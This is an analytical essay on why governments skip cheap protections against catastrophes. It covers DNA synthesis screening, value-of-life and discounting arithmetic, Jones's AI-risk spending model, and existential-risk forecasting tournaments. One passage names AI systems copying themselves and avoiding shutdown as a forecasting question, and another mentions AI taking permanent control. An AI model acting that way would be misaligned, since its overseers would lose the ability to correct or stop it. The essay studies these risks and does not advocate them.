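# Why governments neglect cheap protection against catastrophe, and what this means for AI safety measures

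## What it means to neglect a cheap measure

Governments spend money and write rules to protect people from everyday dangers such as road accidents and dirty air, and many first check whether the protection is worth its cost. Some researchers argue that certain inexpensive measures against much rarer and larger disasters, such as pandemics, nuclear war or accidents with advanced AI, would pass the same check, and that governments still do not adopt them. If that is right, the reasons matter to anyone who wants governments to adopt AI safety measures, since several of these also look inexpensive and guard against mostly future harms.

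### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories order custom strands of DNA and RNA online from companies that make and ship them. Vaccine developers depend on this trade, but someone who wanted to build a virus could use it too. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, and *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins its history of American precautions with that event. The main precaution is screening, in which a supplier compares each order with a list of dangerous sequences. If it finds a match, it looks into the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order.

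The estimated benefits of this measure exceed its cost. According to RAND Europe's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026), a mandatory rule across the EU would avoid about €6 of losses for every €1 spent. *Competitive Compliance*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, cites a British analysis with a lower return of about £3.50 per £1. Suppliers want a rule too. Gammack, who wrote *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, heads a company that screens its orders and can lose business to rivals that don't. In June 2026, life scientists, technologists and former White House officials asked Congress for mandatory screening in an open letter published by GEN, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*. They described it as among the "least disruptive biosecurity measures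 available".

The United States still has no such law. On November 5, 2026, 15 months after the deadline in the president's executive order, the White House issued a policy that requires people with federal life-science funding to buy only from certified suppliers. It takes full effect in October 2027. The policy does not cover private laboratories, companies or individuals, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, explains in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* A week later, bills that could close this gap were pending in both houses of Congress.

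The benefit of screening is uncertain. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, warned in *Gene Synthesis Screening* (2024) that a sophisticated state or group could make its material without a commercial supplier. The commission expected screening to work best against accidental orders and unskilled attackers. So the American gap may be a failure, or it may reflect a reasonable guess that the rule would achieve less than its supporters hope. Deciding which it is requires a way to value a small reduction in a small risk.

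### Putting a value on a small chance

A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, set the threshold at 5 billion deaths. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) uses a broader definition that includes any risk with the potential to cause death on a global scale. The definition matters because most of the benefit that RAND Europe found comes from preventing pandemics on the scale of COVID-19 or the 1918 influenza, which fall far short of 5 billion deaths. A measure can be worth its cost for preventing disasters of that size alone, and any protection it gives against the very largest ones is an additional benefit.

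Mitigation means action taken beforehand that makes a catastrophe less likely, as screening does, or less harmful, as a stockpile of protective masks does.

Suppose a disaster would kill 1 million people, and a government could buy a $10 million measure that cuts its probability by 0.001 percentage points (pp), or one in 100,000. (A fall from 2% to 1.9% is 0.1pp.) Multiplying the deaths by the change in probability gives the measure's expected benefit, which is an average over all the ways things could go. Here it is 10 lives saved, at $1 million each. The money would change nothing in 99,999 cases out of 100,000 and save a million people in the remaining one, and nobody could tell afterwards which case had occurred.

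Cost-benefit analysis compares a measure's costs with its expected benefits, both expressed in money. To express lives in money, economists use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying this year, together they would pay $14.2 million to avoid one death on average. This is the current American figure, from the Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), whose table now runs to 2025. According to Shulman and Thornley, American agencies mostly infer such figures from the extra pay for risky jobs, while European agencies tend to ask people directly.

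If each life is valued at $14.2 million, the hypothetical measure brings $142 million of benefit for $10 million. The result depends on whose lives are counted. If the million deaths would be spread evenly across the world, and an American agency counted only Americans (about 4% of humanity), the benefit would drop below $6 million, which is less than the measure costs.

Whether a measure passes also depends on when the benefit arrives. The discount rate is the yearly percentage by which analysts mark down future costs and benefits. American agencies must run their analyses at both 3% and 7%, according to *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192*, from the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews federal regulations. The underlying guidance dates from 2003. The government replaced it in 2023 and restored it in February 2025, according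 to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. If the $142 million benefit comes ten years from now, it is worth about $106 million today at 3% and $72 million at 7%. If it comes in fifty years, it is worth $32 million at 3%, which is still enough to pass, but less than $5 million at 7%, which is not.

Real analyses follow the same pattern with many more inputs. In a survey RAND Europe used, experts put the yearly chance of a biological event about as harmful as COVID-19 at 1.5%, and RAND Europe cautiously used 1% for 2027. It multiplied this by the chance that the event would start in the EU with a DNA order, by the chance that screening would stop it, and by the harm. It discounted at 4%, the usual European rate. Because most of these numbers are uncertain, it calculated the result 1,000 times, each time drawing random values for more than 200 inputs. It also assumed that screening cannot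 reduce the roughly one quarter of the risk that comes from accidents in laboratories permitted to handle dangerous pathogens.

This is careful work, though Sentinel Bio, a philanthropic funder of biosecurity projects, commissioned it. No known pandemic has begun with an order to a DNA company, so the analysts had to rely on judgement for that step. The 1,000 random draws show how much the result changes when that judgement varies slightly, but not whether the judgement is right, so the number of draws shouldn't add much confidence.

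### Cheap and cost-effective

A measure is cheap if its cost is small relative to the budget or industry that would bear it, and cost-effective if its benefits exceed its costs. Shulman and Thornley describe a ten-year programme against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost up to $400 billion. They calculate that it would be worth more than that to Americans alone, which would make it cost-effective but not cheap. A legislature may hesitate to spend $400 billion because of the effect on taxes and other programmes, but it can't give that reason for refusing to spend $10 million.

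Some cheap measures would prevent almost nothing, such as a law that required screening only from companies that already screen.

Whether DNA screening is cheap depends on who pays. RAND Europe put the net gain from a mandatory rule at €4.6 billion a year, which, with a benefit-to-cost ratio of 6 to 1, implies a yearly cost of a little under €1 billion. Public administration accounts for a small part of that, while most falls on suppliers and researchers, partly through lost work. The analysts expected a mandatory rule to reduce orders in the EU by 0.6%, and valued each lost order at €1,000. They call the cost of screening modest compared with total spending on research and development, which seems fair, but it may not be modest for a small DNA company. They probably overestimated the cost, since they allowed €100 for investigating each suspicious order and some companies report paying about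 $20 for a customer check.

### What counts as neglect

From here on, "neglect" means failing, without a good reason, to adopt a measure that passes the government's own tests. Several other situations look much like neglect from the outside.

Sometimes nobody has proposed the measure. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, points out that OIRA reviews the rules that agencies bring to it and has little say over what they work on. Agencies therefore apply cost-benefit analysis to their proposals, and hardly anyone applies it to a decision to do nothing. Livermore regards this as a serious fault, and it may well be one. But when an idea has appeared only in a journal article, the failure to adopt it is weak evidence of how officials treat measures they have seen.

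In other cases officials have considered the measure and sensibly rejected it. They may doubt that it would work, as the biotechnology commission doubted that screening would stop a capable attacker. They may also have more worthwhile measures than it makes sense to fund. Martin and Pindyck (2014), in *Averting Catastrophes*, argue that when a society faces several possible catastrophes, each measure may pass the simple test on its own and the society may still do better not to buy them all, because paying for one changes what the others are worth. This matters most for programmes that take a noticeable share of national income, so it is a weaker reason to refuse a measure that costs $10 million.

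A government can also neglect a measure by adopting it on paper without funding or enforcing it. American policy on nucleic acid synthesis screening has been close to this. The government published a screening framework in April 2024, and in May 2025 a new executive order told agencies to revise or replace it, according to a notice on *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the federal health preparedness agency. The replacement took until November 2026. It relies on the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write the standards and test the screening software, and NTI notes that these duties depend on available funding. If the money doesn't come, the country will still lack the protection even though officials have accepted the case for screening. The cause would then be budgets and administration, so a better argument for screening would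 not help.

The remaining gap in the DNA example is fairly narrow. The United States has no binding screening rule for buyers without federal money, though legislators have had proposals to consider. The favourable estimates come from the EU and Britain, and AEI only expects an American one to be similar. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists gridlock in Congress among the obstacles, which explains the delay but doesn't justify it. Leaving a bill waiting for a year isn't the same as refusing it, but suppliers set up their voluntary system in 2009, and the weakness of a voluntary system was always easy to see. This looks like neglect, though probably mild, and Congress could end much of it by passing one bill.

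### The argument and what would refute it

One example proves little. The broader claim, that governments systematically neglect cheap protection and will do the same with AI, is an argument with four premises:

1. Some cheap measures against catastrophe pass the tests that governments apply to other spending.
2. Governments decline these measures.
3. General political causes explain why, such as the way voters pay attention, the influence of organised interests, rivalry between states, and the division of work among agencies.
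4. Those causes also act on AI safety measures.

Premise 1 would fail if the good results disappeared once analysts used only probabilities that evidence can support. The invented measure still passes if the true cut in risk is a tenth of the estimate, but it fails if the true cut is a twentieth. No one can observe the difference between the estimated cut, one chance in 100,000, and a twentieth of it, one in 2 million.

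The evidence for premise 2 may come from a biased sample, because advocates write about the protections that are missing and have less reason to write about the ones that governments quietly adopted. If governments usually adopt a cheap and well-supported measure within a few years of learning about it, the famous omissions are exceptions and the premise fails. It would also fail if governments had good reasons for most of their refusals.

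An explanation like premise 3's has to account for why governments adopted some measures and declined others. If voters ignored both kinds equally, inattention alone can't explain the difference. Perhaps each refusal had its own cause, such as a particular committee or a missed deadline, and nothing general connects them. Industry opposition, a popular explanation, fits DNA screening badly, because much of the industry that would bear the cost is asking for the rule.

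This report tests premise 4 on two measures. One is incident reporting, a duty or channel for telling an authority about AI failures and near misses (failures that could have caused serious harm but did not). Its direct cost is mostly staff time at the companies that write the reports and the authority that reads them.

In a compute-use audit, an outside party checks how much compute a developer used and for what. Compute is the computing work used to train or run an AI model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Some laws impose duties for models trained with more than a set amount of compute, called a compute threshold, and an audit could show whether a developer has crossed it.

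Premise 4 would be wrong if governments were already adopting such measures at a normal pace, or if voters and frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models) were pushing for them hard enough to overcome the usual obstacles. It would also be wrong if officials were holding back for reasons specific to AI, for instance because an audit might expose trade secrets or because they expect any rule to be out of date within a year.

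## The cost-benefit case for preventing catastrophe

The most direct support for premise 1, that some protection against catastrophe passes the government's own tests, is Shulman and Thornley's calculation in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). Longtermism is the view that improving the distant future is one of today's main moral priorities. They wanted to show that even a government that rejects this view has good reason to spend far more on preventing catastrophes. They therefore counted only American deaths and valued them the way the Department of Transportation values road deaths.

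### From a 17% risk to $646 billion

The calculation starts from estimates by Toby Ord, a philosopher who wrote a book on existential catastrophes, which permanently destroy humanity's potential. Ord put the chance of one over the next hundred years at 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics. He reached the AI figure by multiplying a 50% chance of human-level AI by a 20% chance that it would end in catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley also use Ord's 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war, and assume that such a war would kill at least 5 billion people.

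If the three risks are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%. That leaves a 17% chance of at least one catastrophe in a century, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is the same in every decade. A catastrophe of this size would kill at least five people in nine, so the average American would have about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

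The 17% mixes different kinds of event. Ord would count AI systems taking permanent control of the world as an existential catastrophe even if fewer than 5 billion people died. The 3% leaves out engineered pandemics that kill 5 billion people but leave survivors who rebuild. These problems matter less than they seem to, because the cost-benefit calculation uses neither the 17% nor the 1.85%. Both figures are there to make the next assumption look modest.

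Shulman and Thornley assume that a ten-year programme would cut the decade's risk by 0.1 percentage points, from 1.85% to 1.75%. The programme would pay for better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, safer laboratories and a Nucleic Acid Observatory, a network that looks for new pathogens in wastewater and waterways. It would also take American missiles off hair-trigger alert and fund research on AI safety. Shulman and Thornley put the cost at $319.6 billion, with about $300 billion for biological threats and $10 billion each for nuclear war and AI, and round the total up to $400 billion.

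The benefit then follows in three steps:

- A cut of 0.1pp in the risk of catastrophe lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055pp. Across 330 million people, that saves at least 181,500 lives on average.
- At $7 million a life, the lowest value in the Department of Transportation's 2021 range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting at 7% a year for ten years means dividing by 1.07¹⁰, or about 1.97, which leaves $646 billion.

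The programme's benefits exceed its cost by $246 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and their share of the benefits, about $517 billion, is by itself more than the cost.

### How the result changes with the assumptions

If cutting the risk by 0.1pp is worth $646 billion, the $400 billion programme breaks even when it cuts the risk by about 0.06pp. The table keeps the cost fixed and changes the other inputs. The department's current value is $14.2 million, and its main value for 2021 was $11.8 million.

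| Value of a life | Discount rate | Cut in risk | Benefit | Benefit per $1 spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $7 million | 7% | 0.1pp | $646 billion | $1.60 |
| $7 million | 3% | 0.1pp | $945 billion | $2.40 |
| $14.2 million | 7% | 0.1pp | $1.3 trillion | $3.30 |
| $14.2 million | 3% | 0.1pp | $1.9 trillion | $4.80 |
| $11.8 million | 3% | 0.5pp | $8.05 trillion | $20 |
| $7 million | 7% | 0.05pp | $323 billion | $0.80 |
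| $14.2 million | 3% | 0.01pp | $192 billion | $0.50 |

Doubling the value of a life and choosing the lower discount rate together triple the benefit. This slightly overstates the benefit relative to the cost, because the $14.2 million is in 2025 prices and the cost estimates are older. The withdrawn 2023 guidance set a single discount rate of 2%, according to the advocacy group EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. At that rate and $7 million a life, the benefit would be a little over $1 trillion. The choice of discount rate therefore matters much less for a measure whose benefits arrive within ten years than for one whose benefits take fifty, where it can determine whether the measure is judged worthwhile.

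The size of the cut in risk matters far more. Shulman and Thornley consider 0.5 percentage points a better estimate than 0.1, and this change accounts for most of the difference between their cautious result and their benefit-cost ratio of over 20 to 1. If the true cut is 0.01 percentage points, the programme fails the cost-benefit test even with the higher value of a life and the lower discount rate.

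Shulman and Thornley also checked the result using quality-adjusted life-years, a health economics measure in which one unit is a year of life in full health. At $100,000 per unit, the benefit is $412 billion, barely more than the cost. Many American analysts still use $50,000, and at that value the programme as a whole costs more than it is worth. Shulman and Thornley reply that the $50,000 figure became popular in the mid-1990s and hasn't been adjusted for inflation since. That seems a fair answer, but the cautious version of their result still has little margin.

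### The argument from pandemics like COVID-19

A second argument, which Shulman and Thornley make in a footnote, does not depend on forecasting an unprecedented event. The economists Cutler and Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion. A programme that lowered the yearly chance of such a pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would avoid an average loss of 0.2% of that amount each year, so it would be worth paying up to $32 billion a year for. About one pandemic this bad has occurred per century, which suggests a yearly risk of 1%, so the programme would have to prevent one such pandemic in five.

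The biological part of the programme costs about $30 billion a year, so its estimated benefit only narrowly exceeds its cost. The benefit may be larger, because Cutler and Summers expected 625,000 American deaths from COVID-19 and the confirmed total later passed 1.2 million.

I think this is the better of the two arguments, since officials can check its main inputs against history. But the rate of one per century is estimated from very few events, and if the real rate is one in two centuries, the programme would have to prevent more than a third of these pandemics to pay for itself. Shulman and Thornley also say a reduction of one fifth is easily achievable, but they don't cite a programme that has achieved it.

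The argument covers only pandemics. No AI disaster on the scale of COVID-19 has occurred, so estimates for AI can't rely on a yearly rate calculated from past disasters.

### Jones's estimate for AI

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) compares the risk that AI causes human extinction with the risk from COVID-19. During the pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a risk of death of about 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. If a life is valued at $10 million, a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year's GDP per person ($85,000). Spread over twenty years, that is about 5% of GDP a year. This is the most it would be worth spending to eliminate the 1% risk entirely, and real spending would only reduce it.

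To allow for this, Jones, an economist at Stanford, built a model in which a typical person divides income *y* between consumption *c* and spending on safety *x*. The person chooses *x* to maximise

*u*(*c*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*)) *βV*, where *c* + *x* = *y*.

Here *u*(*c*) is the well-being that comes from consumption now, *δ*(*x*) is the chance of extinction at the end of the period, and *βV* is the discounted value of the rest of the person's life. More spending means less consumption but a better chance of having a future. The extinction risk falls with spending according to

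*δ*(*x*) = (1 − *φ*)*δ*₀ + *φδ*₀*e*^(−*αNx*).

The risk without any spending is *δ*₀. Spending can remove at most a share *φ* of that risk, and *αN* determines how quickly the risk falls as spending rises.

In the baseline, Jones assumes that the risk is 1%, that it arrives after ten years, and that spending can remove at most half of it. Spending one full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The baseline gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, Jones finds that the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Giving moderate weight to one future generation as large as the present one raises the share to 29.5%.

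Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with random ones. For instance, the initial risk varied evenly between 0% and 2%, and the share of it that could be removed varied between 0% and 100%. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1% of GDP. It was worth spending at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs, and best to spend nothing in 33.1%. In the runs where it was best to spend nothing, the risk was low and the ways of reducing it were ineffective.

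These percentages look too high, at least in the March 2025 draft. Jones calculates that eliminating the half of the risk that spending can remove is worth 60% of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years adds up to 158% of one year's GDP, and it removes only two thirds of that half, which is worth about 40%. The recommended spending is therefore about four times the value of the risk reduction. This seems to happen because the formula subtracts only one year of lost consumption, although the spending continues for ten. If it subtracted all ten years, the first dollar spent in the baseline would return only about 40 cents in benefits, and the best amount to spend would be zero.

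Spending on AI safety would still be worthwhile in the corrected baseline if a year's GDP, about $28 trillion, would eliminate more than roughly 80% of the removable risk instead of half. Nobody knows whether it would, and a smooth curve for the whole economy is little help in judging whether a particular $10 million project is a good one. Jones told Gilson (2026), who wrote about the work for Stanford's business school, that he could not say exactly what the right number was.

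Andrew Leigh, an Australian minister, nevertheless cited the estimate in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026). He gave "above 8 per cent of GDP" as the baseline result, but that figure is the average of the random runs.

Other economists have found similarly large values for complete safety. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate that it would be worth giving up 70% or more of yearly consumption to reduce an immediate 10% risk of extinction to zero. Such results show that people have a great deal to lose, but governments also need to know how much risk their spending would remove, which these results don't show.

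### Would the programme cut the risk by 0.1pp?

Shulman and Thornley say they lack the space to fully defend the 0.1-percentage-point figure, so they offer a thought experiment. It involves a huge number of worlds that share everything we know about ours but differ in what we are unsure of, with each possibility occurring as often as the evidence suggests it should. If the evidence gives a candidate a 55% chance of winning an election, the candidate wins in 55% of the worlds. They claim that the programme would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of these worlds, which they consider a low bar.

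The thought experiment makes the number easier to picture, but it adds no evidence. Anyone who doubts that the programme would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points will also doubt that it would save one world in 1,000.

The share of catastrophes the programme must stop to break even depends on how likely catastrophes are. If the risk is 1.85%, about 18 of the 1,000 worlds suffer a catastrophe this decade, and the programme has to stop about 3% of those catastrophes to break even. It is easy to believe that $400 billion could do that. If the risk is really 0.2%, only two worlds suffer one, and the programme has to stop nearly a third, which is much harder to believe. The reliability of the 17% figure therefore matters, even though the figure doesn't appear in the calculation.

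The measures would also have to work quickly. The calculation counts only catastrophes prevented within ten years, but vaccines, monitoring networks and research take years to produce results. Shulman and Thornley could answer that they leave out any protection that lasts beyond the decade. They acknowledge that experts disagree about what the proposed measures against nuclear war would do.

Their preferred figure of 0.5pp would mean removing more than a quarter of all the risk, which needs stronger support than they give it. On Ord's numbers, engineered pandemics account for only about 0.3pp of the decade's risk. Even if the $300 billion for biological threats eliminated that risk, the $20 billion for AI and nuclear war would have to provide the remaining 0.2pp. Counting pandemics that kill billions but let humanity recover would narrow this gap by an unknown amount. The cautious figure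 of 0.1pp is plausible if the risk is anywhere near Ord's estimate, but I would not rely on the ratio of over 20.

### Ord's objections

Ord was among the critics of a draft that Shulman and Thornley posted online. He welcomed cost-benefit analysis of these risks and was sympathetic to the argument that the interests of people alive today are enough to justify substantial spending, but he didn't think the argument quite succeeded. He doubted that the draft's numbers were good enough to secure adequate funding even in the United States, and he thought the package would fail by a wide margin in a smaller country such as Britain.

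His main objection was to judging the programme by its average return. A government can fund some parts without the others, and it should fund each part only as long as the next dollar brings more than a dollar of benefit. If the whole programme only just passes a cost-benefit test, and some parts are much better than others, the worse parts probably fail it, so a government that followed its own rules would buy a smaller package.

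Thornley agreed that this was important, and replied that the programme only just passes because the draft used cautious assumptions throughout. It rounded the cost up, took the lowest value of a life and the highest discount rate, and placed all the costs at the start and all the benefits at the end. It also ignored smaller catastrophes. With more realistic inputs, he thought, each part would plausibly pass. In response, he added the paragraph with the 0.5-percentage-point cut and the ratio of over 20, which are the most favourable numbers in the paper.

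Dividing the programme by type of threat suggests that both were partly right. The table below keeps the cautious value of a life and discount rate, and uses Ord's estimates of the risk.

| Part of the programme | Cost | Risk this decade | Cut needed to break even | Share of that risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemics | $300 billion | 0.30% | 0.046pp | 15% |
| Nuclear war | $10 billion | 0.51% | 0.0015pp | 0.3% |
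| AI | $10 billion | 1.05% | 0.0015pp | 0.15% |

The AI and nuclear parts need to achieve very little to justify their cost, so they could still be worth funding even if Ord's risk estimates are many times too high. The pandemic part, which takes most of the money, has to remove about 15% of the risk it targets. The case for it depends much more on the benefit of preventing pandemics like COVID-19, which the main calculation leaves out. The pandemic part also combines measures with very different costs. The Nucleic Acid Observatory alone would cost $122 billion over the decade, while the proposed budget for the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, is $80 million a year. One could easily be worth funding and the other not. The parts can also overlap, which reduces their combined effect.

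Ord's next objection was that officials usually distrust a large spending decision that depends on a speculative number, and that the programme would not be a high priority even if it were worth funding in principle. Thornley accepted that speculative estimates are a major problem, but suggested stressing that a speculative estimate, if unbiased, is as likely to be too low as too high. That is true, but it is hard to know whether an estimate is unbiased, particularly when it comes from people who chose to study catastrophes because they worry about them. Officials can reasonably ask for better evidence before spending $400 billion, but weak evidence is less of an excuse for not funding a measure that costs $10 million.

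They also disagreed about politics. Ord thought that cost-benefit arguments have some influence on civil servants but little on voters or elected politicians, many of whom find them boring or even repellent. He wanted advocates to appeal to concern for future generations as well, and rejected any suggestion that this is undemocratic, since people admire leaders who persuaded the public of something it had not yet seen. Thornley replied that he and Shulman accept such appeals, but object to governments imposing heavy burdens that go far beyond what citizens are willing to pay for. They propose that a measure should pass a cost-benefit test, and that advocates can use any honest argument to get the measure adopted. The test can include what people would pay out of concern for future generations. If every American would give $5 a year for this reason, that would justify spending $1.65 billion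 a year on refuges where survivors could rebuild civilisation.

If Ord is right about politicians, they can fail to adopt a measure that passes the cost-benefit test because they don't care much about the test. That would explain some neglect even if the calculations are correct.

The method has a different weakness when applied to cheap measures. With the same cautious inputs, a $10 million measure breaks even if it lowers the decade's risk of global catastrophe by 1 in 65 million. No official could distinguish that reduction from zero, so almost any proposal with a plausible rationale would pass, including useless ones. A good benefit-cost ratio is therefore weak evidence for a particular cheap measure. A clear account of how the measure works, or a record of preventing smaller disasters, would be better evidence.

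## What forecasts of rare catastrophes can support

Whether the $400 billion programme breaks even depends on how likely catastrophes are. No event has ever killed 5 billion people, so analysts can't calculate a rate from history. They work from near misses, smaller disasters, models or plain judgement, and the published estimates that Shulman and Thornley rely on mix all of these.

### Where the probabilities come from

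For nuclear war, an analyst can estimate how often dangerous crises occur and multiply that by the chance that a crisis ends in war. Historians can help with the first number, but the second is a guess because no crisis between nuclear powers has yet ended that way. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate by Hellman, an engineer, for wars between the United States and Russia that start like the Cuban Missile Crisis. He put the yearly chance at between 0.02% and 0.5%, a 25-fold range.

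Smaller disasters are common enough to count, and analysts can extend the pattern to larger ones. They often assume a power law, in which an event *k* times larger is *k*^*α* times rarer. Suppose epidemics that kill at least a million people occur once every 25 years. If *α* is 0.5, the yearly chance of one that kills at least a billion is about 0.13%. If *α* is 1, it is 0.004%, about 30 times lower. A short record of small events can't determine *α* precisely. The method also assumes that the largest disasters have the same causes as the small ones, which may be wrong for an engineered virus or an AI system that escapes control.

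Modellers split a catastrophe into steps and estimate each one. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies this to harms that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, might make easier to cause. It links each step to a measure of what an LLM can do, and experts then estimate how a given level of ability would change that step. They use a Delphi study, in which they answer separately, see the group's answers and revise their own. Errors build up along the chain. If a model multiplies six probabilities and each is 1.5 times too high, the result is about 11 times too high. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a specialist workshop, checking estimates against real outcomes remains unsolved, and groups of experts disagree so much that even their answers are an uncertain baseline.

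The remaining method is judgement, which the other methods also need at some point. Answers can depend heavily on how the question is asked. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public how likely human extinction was. Those who answered in odds (such as 1 in 10,000) gave estimates about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages, according to the discussion under the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. An employee of the institute thought that experts and practised forecasters would be less affected, but added that researchers have hardly studied forecasts of low probabilities.

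### Why ten quiet years prove little

Good forecasters normally earn trust by being right, but rare catastrophes give them almost no chance to do so. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of a catastrophe at 0.1% a year and another at 1%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 99% under the first forecast and about 90% under the second. After ten such years, someone who trusted the two equally at the start should favour the lower forecast by only 52% to 48%. It would take about 250 years without a catastrophe to favour it by ten to one. If a catastrophe happened in the first year, they should favour the higher forecast by ten to one, but it would be too late to help prevent that catastrophe.

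Researchers can get more evidence by scoring each forecaster on many rare events. Across 1,000 unrelated questions, a forecaster who answers 0.1% every time expects one event, and one who answers 1% expects ten, so the results would show which forecaster was closer. But skill at predicting coups or earthquakes may not carry over to AI. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) concluded that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback comes slowly and it is hard to find short-run events that stand in for long-run ones.

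### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Karger and Tetlock then helped run a tournament designed around these problems. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts answered questions on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over a year or two. Participants made their own forecasts, then exchanged reasons in teams and revised their forecasts. The institute paid bonuses for persuasive arguments.

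For questions about the years after 2030, the institute used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predict the other participants' answers and score well if those predictions are accurate. This rewards people who understand the range of opinion, but it can't reveal an error that the whole group shares.

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster gave a 9% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and the median expert gave 20%. The two groups differed most on AI. Hadshar, who wrote up the results with the institute, reports that the median superforecaster gave AI a 2.13% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, while the median AI expert gave it 12%. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 0.38% and 3%. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors.

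Participants with high reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates. That would favour the superforecasters if such scores predict accuracy over decades, but nobody knows whether they do. The superforecasters' advantage also came from predicting one another's forecasts, and many of them had discussed forecasts together for years. The experts were an unusual sample. Only 30 AI experts answered the question about an AI catastrophe. Of all the experts, 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and worry about extinction is common in that movement. About half of the experts dropped out before the end.

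Four months of debate changed few participants' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views because decades would pass before they could be embarrassed by a wrong forecast. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, which fits that suspicion but also fits a sincere belief that the danger is decades away.

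In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. After eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 had moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, and both thought AI would very probably outperform people at most economically relevant thinking by 2100. They disagreed about how fast the world changes and how far to trust arguments with many theoretical steps. They also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might bring their estimates closer. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down, but the institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap.

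### What the next few years showed

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across four such measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

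Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither did better than simply predicting that nothing would change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. The institute found no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-run risk. The results are a reason to trust the experts somewhat more about the speed of AI progress. They are much weaker evidence about its danger, since someone can foresee rapid progress and still expect people to control AI.

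Newer forecasts separate those two issues. The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public, in a project that *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes. In May and June 2026 it asked about the risk of an AI catastrophe, using the same definition of more than 10% of humanity dying within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The corresponding estimates for 2030 were 0.08% and 1%. Much of the disagreement about danger may therefore be disagreement about how fast AI will progress, and those predictions can be checked within a few years.

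The panel also forecast smaller harms. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance. These forecasts are easier to check, though a good record of forecasting accidents that kill 50 people would only partly support a forecast about hundreds of millions of deaths.

### How much safeguards would lower biological risk

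Most of these forecasts estimate the size of a risk. Few studies estimate how much a particular measure would reduce it. One exception is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), which surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

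The median expert's baseline was 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving problems in virus experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025.

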